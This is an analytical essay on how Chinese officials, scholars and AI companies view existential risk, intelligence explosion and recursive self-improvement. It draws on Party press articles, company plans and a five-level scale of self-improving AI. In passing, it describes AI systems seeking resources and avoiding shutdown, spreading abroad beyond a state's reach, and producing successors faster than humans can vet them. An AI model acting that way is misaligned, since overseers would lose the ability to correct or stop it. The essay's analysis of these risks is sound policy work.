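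Chinese scholars had also written openly about extinction. In *人工智能生存性风险* ("Existential risks of artificial intelligence", 2024), Yao Xu and Zhang Ao of Fudan University traced most of the present danger to AI whose goals deviate from what people intended, and discussed human extinction as the possible outcome. The *Qiushi* passage also connects deviating goals with extinction.

The boldest earlier example came from *People's Daily*, which also belongs to the Central Committee. On 9 January 2026 it published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng doubted that present methods of training AI on human feedback would work on a superintelligence. He thought it would be safer if the system developed moral intuition and empathy of its own.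 He also wanted an international body with the power to act, because even if one country built the first superintelligence alone, it could not make it safe for everyone without other countries' help.

Zeng then told *People's Daily* (人民日报, 2026) that it would be better to slow down a little and build solid foundations for safety than to rush and lead human society into a danger from which it could never recover. The *Qiushi* article, published ten months later, left this out. The state-owned English-language newspaper *China Daily* ran excerpts of Zeng's remarks in February as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026), with a note that the views were not its own.

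The Party press was calmer elsewhere. In June, Yang wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts* that the panic about machines replacing humans was a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and presented AI as a tool. The OpenAI incident the next month made loss of control harder to dismiss. Zhong Yan's commentary cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and Elon Musk's view that it might threaten human survival. Both warnings came from foreigners, and Zhong Yan partly blamed the incident on America's market-led approach to AI.

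In an August *People's Daily* commentary, *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* ("Mastering the thousand-*li* horse of AI"), Meng Fanzhe (2026) drew another lesson from the break-in. Safety restrictions had stopped several closed models from helping to analyse the attack, so Hugging Face's engineers completed the investigation with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Meng argued that AI safety was falling behind the technology and that open Chinese models were part of the answer. Later that month, Chen and Li warned that loss of control could harm human welfare, a much weaker claim than that it could threaten human survival.

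The government sounded more dismissive in September, when researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about extinction. Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in the same month Beijing turned down American calls to slow development and the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Even so, Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worried Anthropic's researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). They apparently objected to the alarm and the proposed slowdown more than to the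 idea that AI could escape control.

### Reactions to the article

Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The most obvious challenge to this judgement is the January interview in *People's Daily*, where Zeng warned of irreversible danger, which is close to existential danger, and also wanted to slow down. But he was an expert giving his own opinion, and he did not explicitly mention human survival. Sheehan's judgement is more convincing if *Qiushi* made the claim in its own name than if the article was a signed essay.

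The judgement carries some weight because Sheehan does not tend to see signs of AGI everywhere in Chinese policy. In September he told Thompson that Americans fit every safety incident and mathematical breakthrough into a story about approaching AGI, while China's leaders look at new evidence without that conclusion in mind. If he is right, the summer's incidents may have done more than American arguments to make a warning like this one acceptable. The Party press began to discuss loss of control much more seriously in July, which fits this explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

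Chinese readers disagreed about what the phrase 智能爆发 meant, and so about whether the journal had endorsed a specific theory or had only said that fast progress is dangerous. The disagreement would help officials, who could cite the article as proof that China takes extreme risks seriously while denying that it expects machines to start improving themselves.

The new language had not caught on by early December. On 1 December *Qiushi*'s website reposted *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speeding up the construction of a safe and controllable system for AI development"), a *People's Daily* essay by Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences. Zhang lists systems getting out of control among the risks to public safety and ethics, and recommends close monitoring, audit records and human backup for high-risk systems, but does not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival.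 The same website's commentator had picked up Xi's remark about the horse within two days, so two weeks was long enough for a new official line to appear there.

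## What Chinese AI companies expect

Chinese AI companies were already talking about AI that improves AI when *Qiushi* warned of an intelligence explosion. Most present recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a way to reach AGI and say much less about what would come after AGI.

### What company leaders have said

In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she was speaking to policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum, a state-backed technology event. Luo said developers had begun to see "an implementable and actionable path" to self-evolution. She was describing a method they could try, not claiming that MiMo had improved itself.

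Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has a more specific plan. Its co-founder Tang Jie told employees about it in an internal letter in July, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). The two-year "Touch High" plan will concentrate the company's resources on long tasks, autonomous agent systems, full self-training and safety governance. iFeng's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) ("The Chinese company most like Anthropic wants to move 'three mountains'") reports that Tang sees the first three as the obstacles between present AI and AGI.

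Tang compares today's models to a knowledgeable consultant who answers one question at a time. A model that could do long tasks would be more like an employee. Given only a goal, it would break the work into steps, use tools, and keep trying for hours or weeks. In an autonomous agent system, one such model would plan, others would write and test code, and another would allocate computing power. If the system's job were to train the next model, Zhipu would have the beginnings of RSI.

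jacquesthibs quotes Zhipu as wanting its next model to be "fully self-training". That is bolder than the July plan, because it ties the goal to one particular model. It is unconfirmed who said it, when and where, but the phrase matches the third area in Tang's letter. Both the letter and the quotation describe something Zhipu still wants to build. What it had released by the summer was GLM-5.2, the downloadable model that Hugging Face's engineers used to investigate the July break-in. Tang's enthusiasm for RSI comes with the warning about human oversight that Li reported in November.

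Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls RSI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, who gives no date or setting for the quotation. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, said something similar in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a meeting of Chinese AI leaders in Beijing. He thought AI was already starting to learn on its own, and he expected gradual change rather than a sudden jump. If by "plain" he means that programmers already use AI to write the code for the next AI, he is describing ordinary engineering, which doesn't imply an intelligence explosion.

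Yao's plans for Tencent are also practical. At a Tencent Cloud conference on 5 June, he said that the company should build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI, as Caijing reported in *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026). One part would make the basic training of models solid, another would turn them into useful products, and a third would explore new kinds of research. He thought that a fairly small model that matched larger ones on most tasks might be worth more in China today. Yao admitted that Tencent had taken wrong turns with its models and products, but called the AI race a "long-term game", according to *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns* (Deng, 2026). Such patience would be harder to maintain if he expected the first company to achieve RSI to leave the others permanently behind.

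None of these leaders describes a complete loop. According to an *Economic Observer* essay republished by Huxiu as *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), the AI in such a loop would have to identify its own shortcomings, propose improvements, carry them out and pass an independent evaluation, with less human labour in each round. In July the essay found only partial or "weak" RSI in the published cases, including those from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

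### Five levels of self-improving AI

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by Duan and colleagues (10 September 2026, revised 15 September), sets out a detailed scale for measuring progress towards a complete loop of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its 35 Chinese authors include researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to iFeng's Chinese explainer, *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026). iFeng writes that RSI begins when a system improves the method of development and passes the improvement to its successor, whereas a model that checks its own answers is only correcting itself.

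The researchers sort systems by how much of the improvement process the AI controls. The definitions in the table follow The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). The right-hand column applies them to an invented example, a programming model that is bad at repairing databases.

| Level | What the AI controls | The database example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | Engineers notice the weakness and plan a set of exercises. The AI writes the exercises and runs the training. |
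| 2 | Finding its weak spots and deciding how to fix them | The AI sees from its test results that it fails on databases, and chooses between more exercises and a new tool. |
| 3 | What it learns next | The AI decides which database problems to practise on, and moves to harder ones when it is ready. |
| 4 | How it adapts after release | The AI meets an unfamiliar database at a customer's company and changes how it works to handle it. |
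| 5 | The improvement process itself | The AI finds a better way to detect and repair weaknesses, and its successor inherits that method. |

Even at Level 5, people can still set the objectives, protect the tests from interference, decide what resources the AI gets and veto a release. The headline of CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention* (2026) therefore overstates the AI's independence. But a veto is only useful if the person holding it can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. If Level 5 systems produced new models faster than anyone could examine them, people might approve most of them without checking them properly.

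Duan and colleagues placed 491 papers on this scale, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2, nearly 19% at Levels 3 and 4, and 5.9% at Level 5. Many of the papers describe small experiments, so the figures are weak evidence of how much of a commercial model's development is automatic. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), a version of the same explainer, puts most current work at Levels 2 and 3. The paper count is a better guide to where Duan and colleagues think the field stands, because it gives numbers and covers all five levels.

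*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes structural from effective recursion. A system has the structure of recursion if it can change its own method of improvement and pass the change on. The recursion is effective only if the new method works better. At least one paper has reached Level 5, but sustained gains over several generations of models remain an open problem, and a Level 5 design may never achieve them.

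*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* also suggests checking whether recursion is effective by giving the old and new improvers the same starting system and the same budget. Suppose the old improver raises a model's test score from 50 to 55. If the new one raises it to 58, the AI has become better at improving AI. If the new one also stops at 55, the latest model may be better than its predecessor, but the next round will not go any faster.

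The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 experiment by researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, shows why outsiders need this kind of check. The system rewrote its own programming agent and kept an archive of earlier versions to build on. Its score on a standard test of software repair rose from 20% to 50%. The system did improve itself, but it could not change the language model inside the agent or the human-written procedure that chose which versions to develop further.

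Duan and colleagues regard programming as the clearest route to RSI, because a test can show within seconds whether a change to software works. Feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive. Zilan Qian finds that many Chinese scientists expect AI to reach human level mainly through contact with the physical world. The difference in feedback counts somewhat against that view, but both views could be right if software research speeds up first and then slows down when it needs facts that only a laboratory or factory can supply.

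A system can rank high on the scale without posing a high risk. American laboratories mostly set their thresholds by how fast AI research goes or how much human labour it replaces. One sign OpenAI treats as critical is a generation's worth of improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If that happens, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has worked out suitable safeguards. A Level 2 system, whose process people designed, might reach this threshold by running thousands of experiments at once, while a slow Level 5 system might never reach it.

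### AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled

jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese AI companies are becoming, or already are, convinced that AGI is coming, but that they don't think the same about superintelligence. The first half of this has good support. Besides Tang and Yao, the founder of DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a closed meeting with investors in May that Thompson describes. Moonshot, another leading developer, also names AGI as its goal. In July Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI over quick profits*, reported that Zhipu was putting it ahead of short-term earnings.

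Many Americans believed otherwise a year earlier. In December 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball said that China "doesn't strike me as being that AGI-pilled". Qian quotes him at the start of *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, next to a Chinese policy text that encourages developers to explore paths to AGI. But Ball was talking about China as a whole, and a government can be less convinced than the companies it regulates.

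The second half of the thesis rests mostly on what Chinese leaders don't say. *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China* (Parekh, 2026) compares the warnings of prominent people in American AI with those of four Chinese voices. Nearly all the Americans named loss of control as the main risk, with Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun as the exceptions, and expected very powerful AI within ten years. The Chinese voices gave no dates. Four voices are too few to represent an industry, and a person can expect superintelligence without publishing a date. But if Chinese executives often discussed superintelligence in public, Parekh would probably have found an example.

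The thesis about companies would help explain why the Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China, as jacquesthibs argued in the earlier post. Western arguments for a slowdown often assume a system far more capable than any person and ask how anyone could control it. An executive planning for a very good digital employee may never accept that assumption, and would listen more readily to an argument about fraud, hacking or unreliable products. But the earlier post and the later impression both come from jacquesthibs, so their agreement adds little independent support.

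A more basic difficulty is that people use these terms for different things. Thompson describes being "AGI-pilled" as spending heavily on models to build a machine smarter than human experts across domains. Such a machine would be well above human level and not far below Bostrom's superintelligence. If Liang or Tang uses "AGI" in this sense, he may already expect much of what an American would call ASI. The thesis is easier to defend as a claim about how far ahead companies plan than as a claim about which abbreviation they use.

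### The experts disagree

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and RSI more than most people think, and called himself an outlier on this. He points to the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and to other laboratories' earnings calls about trying to unleash RSI. Earnings calls are better evidence than most publicity because investors can hold executives to what they say there. His account supports the first half of jacquesthibs's thesis but casts some doubt on the second, because a company that expects AI to keep improving itself needs a reason to think it will stop at human level.

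Matt Sheehan sees a greater distance between the two countries. He says that Xi regards AI as a way to help a huge number of other industries, and that China's biggest AI policy of recent years, "AI+", is about adding AI to fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. Sheehan is mainly describing political leaders, though, while Chorzempa is describing companies. Both can be right if Beijing wants better factories, the laboratories want AGI, and the same models serve both purposes.

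Qian's emphasis on robotics conflicts more directly with Chorzempa's view. The evidence from 2026 supports Chorzempa about the companies, since Luo, Tang and Yao all talked about software that helps to build software. Qian may still be right about Chinese scientists in general, most of whom don't work for these companies.

Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter ChinaTalk, thinks that people who build AI in the West have been deeply influenced by the science fiction they read when they were young, such as Iain M. Banks's novels about a society run by benevolent machines. This might explain why Americans talk about superintelligence so readily, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

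### Two hard cases

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, is the clearest counterexample to the thesis. At the company's Apsara cloud conference in Hangzhou in September 2025, he said that AGI was now a certainty and only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that surpassed humans in every respect. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from people, then assists them, and finally surpasses them by improving itself. The last stage is recursive self-improvement (RSI) leading to superintelligence, and Wu announced it as the direction of one of China's largest technology companies more than a year before jacquesthibs's post.

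Wu also differs from the American picture, because he said superintelligence would cure diseases and discover new materials and did not dwell on the possibility of people losing control of it. Being "ASI-pilled" can mean expecting superintelligence or fearing it, and Wu was ASI-pilled only in the first sense. The thesis holds as a claim about what most Chinese companies worry about, but not as a claim that none of them aims beyond AGI.

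*How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, published by the Chinese business publication Yicai Global on 26 August 2026, is a weaker counterexample. Yang Yanqing of ShanghaiTech University and the commentator An Xu write that leading companies and research institutions are turning from AGI towards superintelligence. They discuss four routes to it: more computing power and data, new model designs, RSI, and large groups of cooperating AI agents. They also give the standard Western argument about loss of control, which is that an AI might try to acquire resources and avoid being shut down whatever its final goal, because both would help it to achieve almost anything.

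But neither author runs an AI company, and by "the world's leading" companies they may mean mostly American ones. The essay shows that educated Chinese readers could find the idea of superintelligence, and the case for worrying about it, in an ordinary news outlet, but not that Chinese AI companies had accepted either.

Yang and An also set a very high bar for superintelligence, which they define as outperforming the combined abilities of organisations with tens of thousands of top human experts in almost every intellectual field. They list several reasons why this may be far away, including shortages of good training data and electricity, and models' poor grasp of the physical world. A developer who agreed with them could decide that AGI was the only goal worth planning for.

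The fourth route makes this decision less safe than it looks. In a May post, Tang used hacking to explain what long tasks would mean. An AI might be no more talented than a top human hacker, but it could work around the clock, and its owner could run thousands of copies. Together, the copies could find more software flaws in a week than any human team. If they also cooperated well, they would be on the way to the kind of superintelligence that Yang and An describe. So a company that plans only for AGI, and then builds the agent systems in Zhipu's plan, could reach superintelligence without making it a goal.

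### Belief, marketing or deference

Executives have several motives when they talk about the future of AI, and the audience is often a clue to which one matters most.

| Speaker | What the company already had | Stated aim | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo Fuli, Xiaomi | The MiMo model | "Self-evolution" | Policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | AGI, partly through full self-training | Employees |
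| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | The Hunyuan models | A long-term organisation based on AGI | A conference for cloud customers |
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | The DeepSeek models | AGI | Investors, in private |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | The Qwen models and a large cloud business | Superintelligence | A conference for cloud customers |

Liang's remarks are probably the best evidence of belief, because he didn't expect the public to hear them. But he was talking to investors, who like ambitious goals. Tang wrote to his own staff, but journalists were reporting on the letter within days, as he may have expected. Two days before he sent it, Zhipu had sold HK$31.375 billion (about US$4 billion) of new shares and promised to spend all the proceeds by the end of 2027, or almost HK$1.8 billion a month. iFeng reads the letter as an explanation of where the money would go.

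The plan may still be sincere. Spending that much on long tasks and self-training suggests that Zhipu believes in them. The evidence would be stronger if Zhipu published how it divided the money, since a company can call almost any ordinary training work a step towards self-improvement.

Wu's speech is easier to explain as marketing. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it would benefit if every business needed enormous amounts of it, whether or not superintelligence arrives. He had promised to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and said at the conference that Alibaba would spend more. Wu could sincerely believe in superintelligence and also see that telling customers about it was good for business.

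Chinese commentators readily suspect the same of Americans. According to the September explainer on Huxiu, the leading American laboratories issue frightening warnings and then use them to justify more spending and rules that only large companies can afford. The explainer is equally critical of the chipmaker Nvidia, which rejects such warnings and profits from selling chips. If many Chinese readers regard talk of catastrophe as a sales technique, a Chinese company has little to gain from copying it, whatever its researchers think in private.

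Deference to the state could also keep executives quiet. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, so a company that announced a system people might be unable to control would be contradicting him. Officials also want AI that helps factories and hospitals, and "AGI" fits that aim more easily than a machine that surpasses humanity. But deference can't explain everything, since Wu publicly named superintelligence as a goal and Luo talked about self-evolution in a room full of officials. The state apparently tolerates the ambition, and companies mainly avoid expressing alarm.

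Statements alone are probably not enough to tell these motives apart. Better evidence would be how much computing power a company gives to automated research, whether it has a plan for stopping a training run that goes wrong, and whether it ever holds back a model that would sell.

### Why the difference matters for safety

A developer who expects AI to become a useful tool at about human level worries mainly that criminals might misuse it and that its mistakes might harm customers. Filters, identity checks, testing and human review help with these problems, and if something goes wrong the developer can withdraw the product and correct it. A developer who expects superintelligence also has to determine, before building the system, whether it would let people correct it.

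Many Chinese officials seem confident that they could correct an AI that went wrong. Lily Kuo suggests in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by The Straits Times, that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. This might well work for a faulty system in one Chinese data centre, because the state has the legal power and the technical means, and few companies would refuse. It would work less well against an AI that had already spread to computers abroad or become indispensable.

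Chinese companies may also expect others to solve the problem first. Chorzempa says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American laboratories' work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and security. This is reasonable when the Americans publish their methods and the models are similar. But a method that works on one model can fail on another, and American companies may keep their best security work secret. The strategy also assumes that the followers will stay behind. If Zhipu succeeded in making a model train itself, it might face problems that nobody else had solved.

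Zhipu's two-year plan includes safety governance as a fourth area, alongside the three that are supposed to produce AGI. Tang sent the letter about a week before Xi's speech in Shanghai, so he was not simply following that speech, although control over AI was already official policy. iFeng's explanation for the fourth area is that people must set limits on AI as it gets past the three obstacles and exceeds human intelligence. If that is also Tang's reason, he is planning for more than a human-level tool, and Zhipu fits the thesis less well than its talk of AGI suggests. The letter as reported doesn't specify any limit, or what result would make Zhipu stop.

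Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, has gone further in testing. Its updated risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, assessed leading models for cyberattacks, manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. The last three are mainly about loss of control. For AI research, the report examined how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, a small-scale version of the problem with RSI. Researchers from the same laboratory helped write the five-level paper, so at least one Chinese institution is studying both how to build self-improving AI and how it might fail.

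A bad result on such a test only informs the research report's readers, whereas OpenAI's policy commits the company, at least on paper, to stop at a certain point. The American thresholds have weaknesses too. Anthropic admits that its threshold for AI that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost has been hard to apply.

The practice that best fits jacquesthibs's thesis is the release of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs in order to run it. Once a company has published them, it cannot recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards. For a human-level tool, the benefits of wider use and outside inspection may justify those risks. A company that believed its next model might resist correction would have a strong reason not to publish it. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 openly the same summer it announced its plan for self-training, which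 makes sense if it expects the danger to come later or not at all.

The government may change this practice for its own reasons. In July Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Such limits could keep powerful models away from foreign rivals and criminals, but would not stop a Chinese company from training a more capable one. The *Economic Observer* essay proposes rules on development itself, including special permits and continuous audits for AI that does most of the research on its successor, and a ban in principle on developing complete RSI without supervision. It also proposes dividing the work so that no system could propose a change, carry it out and judge the result by itself.
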